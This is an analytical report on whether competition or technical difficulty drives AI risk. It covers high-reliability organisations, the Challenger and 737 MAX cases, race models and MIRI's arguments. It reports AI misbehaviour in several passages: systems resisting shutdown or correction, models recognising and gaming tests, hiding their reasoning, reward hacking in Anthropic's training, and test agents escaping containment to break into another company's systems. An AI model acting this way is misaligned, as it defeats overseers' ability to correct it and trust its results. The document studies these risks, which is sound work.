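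Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the wider research also covered air traffic control, power grids and nuclear plants. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At least three people, supervised by a senior officer, control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

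Researchers later credited five practices for such records: staff look constantly for small failures, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people with the most relevant experience decide. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) presents this approach as a solution to Perrow's dilemma about management, because the organisation sets shared goals centrally and leaves many decisions to the operators.

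Some AI researchers want to copy these organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that wherever AI does high-risk work, the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that lessons from such organisations might someday become quantitative rules for handing tasks to powerful AI.

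Leveson and colleagues doubt that the lessons transfer so easily. The researchers who studied these organisations chose them for their good records, so they could not tell whether the practices had caused the records. The organisations also worked in unusual conditions, with slowly changing technology and staff who understood nearly all of its technical details. The researchers observed the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Air traffic control was safe largely because its designers had kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. Letting a sailor call off a landing works because a plane can almost always circle again safely at sea, but at a busy airport a plane that circles again may cross another's path.

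Two other works suggest caution about the evidence. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent their larger organisations. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a study of air traffic control, finds a gap between the theory and practice.

A frontier developer could adopt all five practices immediately, but it could not give its staff nearly complete knowledge of how its models work. It could slow technical change only by releasing fewer new models.

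### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and the interests of rival groups and pressure to get the job done took priority over safety. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices may do more harm than good. This summary comes from Perrow, who had a stake in the dispute, but he had earlier described a similar disregard for rules at a US Air Force base. Pilots routinely flew near a nuclear power plant in Michigan despite the base's regular warnings, and a bomber heading directly for the plant crashed two miles short of it.

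Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's near misses might show how lucky people had been or how well the defences worked. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record rules out a high risk but not a worrying one. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of 60 years without one would still have been about 55 per cent (0.99⁶⁰). A good record over a few years is even weaker evidence that the risk of a rare catastrophe from AI is low.

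### Normalisation of deviance

Careful organisations can also become less careful without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the practice gradually comes to seem normal. She developed the idea in a study of the Challenger disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise that study in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

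On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol told NASA that the O-rings might fail in the cold. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had recorded O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but it looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, which made another delay harder to accept. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by that night it expected the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan stressed that the managers were competent people who sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

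The Challenger accident had a partly structural cause within NASA, because different managers with the same history behind them might also have decided to launch. But NASA as a whole could have waited for warmer weather without any rival's agreement. Under the one-actor test, with NASA as the actor, the accident was therefore a competence failure, even though the individuals were competent.

Outside competition played a larger part in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its old 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Airlines would also avoid costly simulator training if regulators certified the plane as a variant of the old one. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. Boeing gradually gave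 the software more authority over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch such errors, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues report that FAA managers overruled the agency's engineers when the engineers raised concerns. Competition helps explain why Boeing modified an old design, but it is a weaker explanation for why the software relied on one sensor. With more care, Boeing could probably have built a safer variant, though this would have required more time or training.

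### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind these disasters are now at work in companies that develop AI:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. They point to competition among the leading developers and between the United States and China.
- False assurance comes from treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. A model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, so developers trust both the model and the tests, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards next time.
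- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, and several safety researchers have left developers complaining that products came first.
- Independent oversight weakens when regulators depend on the companies they regulate. AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, as Boeing did for the FAA.

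They say the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the earlier disasters and appear together in AI. Their own accounts contradict the first claim, since they find production pressure and false assurance in the Challenger decision, and production pressure and weak oversight at Boeing.

The larger problem is that all the earlier cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often the mechanisms lead to failure. Suppose 100 companies work under heavy production pressure and three of them have a disaster. A study of those three would find pressure every time, even though the other 97 worked under heavy pressure without a disaster. *Accidents, Normal* makes the same criticism of accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant without checking whether safe plants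 have them too.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as evidence that the mechanisms are general. But if the mechanisms are present in aviation, which has few accidents, finding them at an AI developer doesn't show that a disaster is likely.

Barkett and colleagues' claim about oversight is their best supported, because anyone can see who writes and enforces the tests. Their claim that standards gradually decline is harder to check. Resignations by researchers and revisions to safety policies are consistent with a decline, but also with companies learning. They propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety evidence, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest declining standards. They have not yet done this study, and they say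 that "consistency is not proof".

### System safety

Leveson and colleagues think both sides of the older debate wrongly assumed that accidents happen because something breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which the engineers regarded as normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Each team had done its job, but nobody had worked out how the legs and the software would interact.

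Their alternative, system safety, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then redesign the system so that those conditions cannot occur, or add controls that return it to a safe state. On this view, only someone responsible for the whole system could have prevented the Mars accident.

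Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this approach to AI (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). They argue that developers test the model and call the result safety, although the model is only one component of a larger system. In one example, a healthcare program used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. In the United States, less money goes to Black patients than to others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias and still missed this. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

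They also warn against treating a good safety culture as something a company can install. An appointed critic has little effect if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality or the critic has no power over the decision. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch were allowed to speak but could not stop it.

System safety is most useful for accidents in which no part of the system works against its operators. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and write about present-day uses. In a loss of control, a misaligned model, unlike a valve or a landing leg, might look for gaps in the controls, including gaps that no analyst had listed. Analysts can still ask who has the authority to shut the model down.

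### What aviation has that AI lacks

Commercial aviation shows that people can make a dangerous, complicated technology very safe. Much of the improvement came from better design. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced, and separate routes for aircraft made air traffic less tightly coupled. Other improvements came from studying failures, and Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". The NTSB investigates crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full, and a separate system collects anonymous reports of problems without assigning blame.

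AI developers could adopt some of these practices now. Barkett and colleagues recommend investigators modelled on the NTSB, anonymous reporting, and safety staff who can stop a release without depending on the managers who want to ship it. They also recommend requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of models, so that developers don't treat a good record as proof.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Investigators could learn from plane crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left evidence they could understand. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but nobody can yet measure an AI model's dangerous tendencies so directly. Aviation also had time to learn. Air traffic control had hardly changed for 30 years when Leveson and colleagues described it in 2009. That stability came with congestion, a trade-off that a company competing to sell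 new models would find hard to accept. Most of the people best able to judge AI systems work for the companies that build them, so an outside investigator would struggle to find independent experts.

AI developers also cannot wait to learn from a catastrophe, because they might have no chance to apply the lesson. They would have to learn from smaller failures, such as the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

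## Does competition force careful developers to cut safety?

Learning from small failures takes time, and a developer that takes the time may lose customers, investors or influence to one that doesn't. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models show the conditions under which a careful developer would lose to its competitors, but they aren't evidence of how companies actually behave. We can compare those conditions with evidence from other industries.

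### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.3 causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

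A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays whenever

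s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety settles at Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. More safety than that would lose it the race, while less would add risk without helping it win.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The second team would give up every precaution to win, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its head start allows. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader has a 40 per cent chance of success and the second team values a rival's success at one half.

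Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
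| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this case for two reasons. The best two teams are usually closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Each team is also less likely to win, and its recklessness only matters if it wins, so it gives up less by being reckless.

More information is dangerous because a team that knows its rival is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams reduces the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

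The one-actor test gives different results for different versions of this race. With two teams, a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader takes full precautions whatever happens, the second team can win with a safety just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent. The leader loses the race but removes most of the risk. If there is also a third team, 0.05 behind the second, the two followers race each other once the leader is out of contention. The second team then chooses a safety of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95 per cent, so the leader's caution makes disaster more likely. If all three teams took full precautions, the risk would be zero.

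### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the result. In their model, if a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, each company shifts its own spending towards speed as more competitors enter, because it has more rivals to outpace.

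They also found that when the number of companies rises above a critical level, the expected value to a company of achieving AGI goes from positive to negative, but the companies race anyway.

An example with invented figures shows how companies can race to build AGI that none of them would build without a rival. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the company that builds it if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing one whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, to the winner, so no company would build it if it were sure that nobody else would. But if a rival is going to build it, staying out is worth −2, because a company that stays out still bears the danger and wins nothing. It would therefore rather race and hope to win.

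UChicago Harris suggests this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly of catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. It may also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every company lets each slow down without falling behind. The behaviour fits the model, but executives who overrate their own chances or carefulness might behave the same way.

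Governments might try to slow the race by limiting computing power. In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that with only a few companies, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend more on both safety and speed. Restricting resources could be a mistake in that case.

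### What one developer's restraint achieves

A company can try to slow the race by promising to go slower itself. UChicago Harris says that competitors should respond to a convincing promise by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. The working paper's abstract claims only that ways of making such commitments can help in some environments.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derived a condition for when rivals slow down. In this model, each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Let N be the number of developers, Π the value of the prize, and B the value that each developer has even if it doesn't win. If all the developers start out alike and one of them slows slightly,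 the others slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when Π/B is smaller. With two developers, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each developer has anyway, and with five, more than fifteen times.

One developer's restraint has two opposite effects on its rivals. It improves their odds of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and become more cautious. But in a crowded field, each developer starts with poor odds. Better odds bring it closer to an even contest, where a little extra speed makes more difference, so it has more reason to rush. A large prize strengthens the incentive for caution.

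Gan also simulated greater restraint. In the simulation, three developers each spend half of their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement. If one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule makes all three almost stop, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

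These results come close to putting numbers on the two tests, with slowness as a proxy for care. Risk falls by 18 percentage points if one developer shows restraint, and by 69 if all three do.

The difference arises from how much safety a developer demands in return for another month of delay. Under a common rule, the developers would accept the month if it reduced the total hazard by 0.25 per cent, which is Gan's monthly discount rate. A racing developer demands a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other two bear the rest, and this triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a month's delay gives its rivals an advantage.

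The 7.5 points are less informative than they look. Gan assumed that developers would spend half of their computing power on research and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, but not that developers are in one. The balance between the two forces also depends on the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 per cent of the difference between racing and a common rule, down from 65. (Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on which force one removes first.)

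Rules that require more safety work reduce risk less if they don't also limit speed. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent made the race less dangerous, so developers raced harder. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same increase in safety research and a common limit on speed, it fell to 4 per cent.

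### When a shared danger restrains rivals

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. An analysis by the research organisation RAND that models competition between states this way suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development, in which case a careful country gains nothing by waiting.

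*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. If so, racing is not always in a country's own interest, and it may be the best choice only for a country that expects its opponent to race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that whether competition leads companies to race depends on the level of danger. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is not stable, and the companies pace themselves. In between, both outcomes are stable, so a company's best choice depends on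 what it expects its rival to do.

Their formulas show how small a risk of disaster can make pacing more profitable than racing. Suppose that both companies' profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if they raced, and that safety research advances half as fast as the companies can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then cut each company's annual profit growth by 2 percentage points. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster above 2 per cent a year, both companies do better by slowing down, even if they care only about profit. But each must still trust the other to do the same.

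*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that even an enormous danger would not deter competitors from deploying. Because a catastrophe would ruin all of them, the risk appears in all of their calculations and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. This seems plausible if the danger is about the same whoever deploys first, but much less so if a leader that stops also stops the danger from growing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

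The models also differ in whether rivals can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, but Gan's developers can't, because they choose one research share and keep to it. This difference also explains why the theorists disagree about whether knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that it does, in a model where teams choose their safety once. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing becomes harder when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company can build a lead before its rival can respond.

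Real developers are more like Fudenberg and Koh's companies in that they release many models and watch each other closely. But they also use models internally before releasing them, and there are more than two developers. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow work on frontier models, the heads of several rivals soon said they supported him. We would expect this support if they believed a slowdown was possible but did not trust each other to start it. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics suspect another motive, and warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

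### Does safety sell?

All of these models treat safety as a cost, but customers sometimes pay for it. Carmakers advertise the safety of their cars. A business that buys an AI system likewise wants one that doesn't leak its data or delete its files. If customers reward safety, competition should produce more of it.

Customers' demand for safety depends on whether they notice the danger and think it worth paying to avoid. Ford once sold seat belts as a $27 option, and only 2 per cent of its buyers took them. Customers have even less reason to pay for safety that mostly protects other people. An AI company's customer would bear only a tiny part of the harm from an engineered pandemic, and would suffer just as much if they had bought from a more careful competitor. To judge whether competition reduces safety, we therefore need to look at the safety measures that don't help a company win customers.

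Vehicle emissions tests are a good example, because a driver gains from passing and everyone else breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The leniency was illegal, but customers valued it. The researchers expected competition to increase leniency most where testers could not easily compete on price. Their result is a correlation, and areas with many testers may differ in other ways, but the lost customers show why an honest tester would feel pressure to pass vehicles that should fail.

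Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the intensity of competition, which they measured by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose.

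Judging by airlines, competition need not force careful companies to cut safety. American airlines have competed freely on fares since 1978, yet commercial flying is very safe. Airlines have good reason to prevent crashes, which kill their own customers and crew and are widely reported. Common minimum safety standards also limit how far a careless airline can undercut a careful one. These protections can still fail, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

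Frontier AI resembles emissions testing in who bears the harm, and it lacks aviation's long record of crashes from which customers could learn. But the emissions studies concern frequent, minor harms and violations of a clear rule, while developers considering a rare catastrophe would also have to think about their own survival. A more direct study would record how long each developer tested each model before release and check whether that time fell when a rival was about to launch. It would also have to account for better tools, since a developer that automates its tests may finish sooner without being less careful.

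Competition can reduce safety even when the danger falls only on the competitors. Anything one company does to improve its chance of winning reduces another's, so together they spend more on winning than is good for them. A company might accept a greater risk to itself just to keep up, as athletes do when they train through injuries. Companies that refuse may drop out, leaving those most willing to take the risk. Harm to outsiders makes this problem worse, because the companies don't bear that harm themselves.

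### How much is it worth to be first?

The pressure to cut safety depends on how much extra speed improves a company's chance of winning. If the winner were chosen at random, extra speed wouldn't help. It also makes little difference to a company that is far ahead or hopelessly behind. The pressure is greatest when companies are close together and being first is worth a great deal.

For many technologies, being first was worth little in the long run. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison became rich, but his success did not change the balance of power, and today all developed countries have electricity. If AI is like electricity in this respect, a country that takes an extra year to make it safe will hardly notice the delay a few decades later.

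Companies can care about smaller advantages than countries do. A company might lose its largest customers over a one-year delay that makes no difference to the balance of power. In Gan's calculations, the race can be dangerous without being winner-take-all. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize only 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level, but that is enough to sustain the race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Halving the effect of a head start lowers the developers' research share from 50 to 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent. Doubling the effect raises the share to its 95 per cent limit and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent.

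A first-mover advantage would matter most if AI could speed up its own development. The developer with the best model could then use it to build a better one, and its rivals might never catch up. Edison's lead did not grow this way, because owning a power station did not make the next invention much easier. Finding evidence on whether a lead in AI grows or fades should therefore be a priority for people who disagree about racing.

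Sharing research would weaken competition between developers. Gan found that if every developer immediately published all its findings on making AI more capable, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real developers keep secrets and publish late, so they keep part of the advantage that full sharing would remove. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals.

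### Can each industry have its own rules?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is one general AI race to worry about. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They accept that companies may race to use AI without enough care, but they expect these races to differ by sector and want regulators to address them that way.

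Self-driving cars fit this argument well. The danger was on the road, where a state could set conditions for testing, and Pennsylvania's developers were more cautious than Uber was under Arizona's weak rules. Hospitals that use AI for diagnosis and banks that use it for lending face different dangers and answer to different regulators. Each regulator can require safety without first stopping a worldwide race, and companies that comply don't lose customers to local rivals, because the rivals must comply too.

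The argument is weaker for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model in a particular industry. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were still being tested, so rules for hospitals, banks or roads would not have applied. A general-purpose model might also help someone make a pathogen, whichever industry its developer had in mind. Countries that compete for military advantage have no common regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, which makes rules for its use seem sufficient. Someone who fears that a developer could lose control of a model in its own laboratory will also want rules for development.

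### What would developers do with more time?

Less competition would give developers more time, but time helps only if they can use it to make AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that developers can. In their model of an AI race, a team that takes full precautions never causes a disaster, so all of the danger comes from careless choices that competition encourages, and none from technical difficulty.

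Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. This figure is a guess too, chosen to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. It has a large effect on the results. If safety research were only three-quarters as productive, racing developers would face an 89 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it had no effect, each month of delay would only lengthen the time developers spent with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would give them no reason to slow down.

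## Could a fully careful developer keep control of a very capable AI?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that full precautions always prevent disaster. We can examine this by imagining a developer with no rivals, plenty of money and a staff that never skips a test or ignores a warning, building an AI system far more capable than any that exists today. If the developer would probably still lose control of the system, the danger comes from technical difficulty, not from carelessness or competition.

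As before, full care does not include refusing to build the system, and the developer must use the methods available now. Without rivals, it could wait decades for better methods, but then new knowledge would have removed the danger, and caution would only have allowed time to gain it.

### Why some researchers think no team could succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, think even a fully careful developer would fail to keep control. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI makes a similar case more briefly in *The Problem* (2025). Both works concern superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability, including scientific and military ones. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless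 governments intervene aggressively and soon.

They argue that any system that completes long, difficult tasks has to notice obstacles and find ways round them, as the chess program Stockfish does when an opponent blocks its plan. Being switched off or retrained is an obstacle to almost any goal, and money, computers and influence help achieve it. They conclude that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and probably the skill to succeed.

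MIRI thinks that present methods cannot reliably give a system the right goal, because training rewards behaviour and different goals can produce the same behaviour. The coding system in Shah and colleagues' example learned to get its changes accepted. As long as reviewers caught every fault, it would act just like a system that aimed to write good software, and training would reward both equally. The two would behave differently only once the first could fool its reviewers. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. The analogy has limits, since evolution could not plan ahead, whereas developers can inspect a model and retrain it, though they can correct only the problems they find.

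Testing may not reveal whether a system is dangerous. MIRI argues that you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe system would pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50 to about 9 per cent. If a dangerous system usually recognises the test and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 49 per cent. In the second case, a careful developer could repeat the test a thousand times and learn almost nothing, because the same system would probably recognise it every time.

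The last part of the argument is that nobody could repair the first critical failure. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot walk over and fix after launch. They can install an antenna for sending software updates, but the probe is still less accessible than a machine on the ground. Similarly, an off switch helps only if the system hasn't disabled it.

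None of this implies that safe superintelligence is impossible. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from the future containing simple methods that work. He gave the example of neural networks, in which researchers used a complicated and fragile mathematical function for decades before discovering that a much simpler one worked better. He complains that we don't have this textbook, and MIRI thinks writing it could take several generations of researchers.

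### A separate claim about today's companies

On a page of the book's website, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without a catastrophe. They add that even if a team could, an AI company would almost unavoidably "fumble", given how seriously companies take the problem today.

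These claims need different evidence. MIRI notes that OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later, after mass resignations. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said that the company had cut corners on safety and left the team short of resources. This supports the claim about companies, but it doesn't show that a well-supported team would have failed. MIRI nevertheless lists the industry's lack of seriousness among its reasons for expecting superintelligence to have the wrong goals, so a reader can easily mistake evidence of carelessness for evidence that care would be useless.

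MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work. It argues that few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and that whoever runs the programme would need that ability to recognise others who have it. MIRI calls this an organisational problem, but by the definitions used here it is closer to technical difficulty, because a careful manager cannot hire expertise that nobody knows how to identify.

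### How much can a developer learn before the critical moment?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a developer might get only one critical try. But in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, he objected that Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected people to learn a great deal from trial and error.

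Yudkowsky's space probe analogy doesn't refute this, because aerospace engineers also learn from tests on the ground, and some probes work. The disagreement is about how closely the last system that is safe to test resembles the first one that is unsafe to test. If progress is gradual, the developer can study each system before building a slightly more capable one, perhaps spending years with AI of roughly human ability. If abilities jump suddenly, the developer may face behaviour it has never seen.

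Even if progress is gradual, the developer has to judge safety at many steps. Suppose it builds ten generations of AI and has a 95 per cent chance of judging each one's safety correctly. Its chance of making no mistakes is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). To raise that above 90 per cent, it needs a 99 per cent chance of being right at each step. If the developer can catch an early mistake later, this calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as fatal.

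A developer might also avoid a critical try. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, links the first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. A careful developer could limit its systems' access to money, networks and laboratories so that this moment never comes. MIRI replies that an AI buried underground without any connections would be useless, and that people build AI because they want it to change the world. But there are many arrangements between a buried machine and an unrestricted one. The imagined developer could accept a much less useful system because no rival would sell a better one, so the case for limiting access is much stronger for it than for any company in a race.

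Optimists also expect dangerous tendencies to appear early, while systems are too weak to do much harm. MIRI answers that the first systems to attempt deception are bad at it, so observers dismiss the danger, and that training a model to avoid suspicious thoughts may only teach it to conceal them. A fully careful developer, by assumption, doesn't dismiss early signs. But the risk of concealment remains, because a developer can be careful and still not know whether it has removed a tendency or only hidden it.

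### Anthropic's attempt to clean up its training

All of these arguments concern systems that nobody has built. The evidence on how much careful development helps comes from current models, and the companies that make those models produced most of it.

Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards the results. A flawed scorer can teach a model reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tried to find such flaws while training its Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one of them, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add more and more disclaimers because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them.

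By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that ran them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

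Much of this was a matter of competence. A fully careful developer would not have used environments faster than it could check them, although commercial pressure may explain why a real one did. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings, and it is now tightening the rules for dismissing them. But it says its detection methods miss other flawed environments. More diligent reviewers wouldn't help with those, because they would have no warnings to review.

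### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

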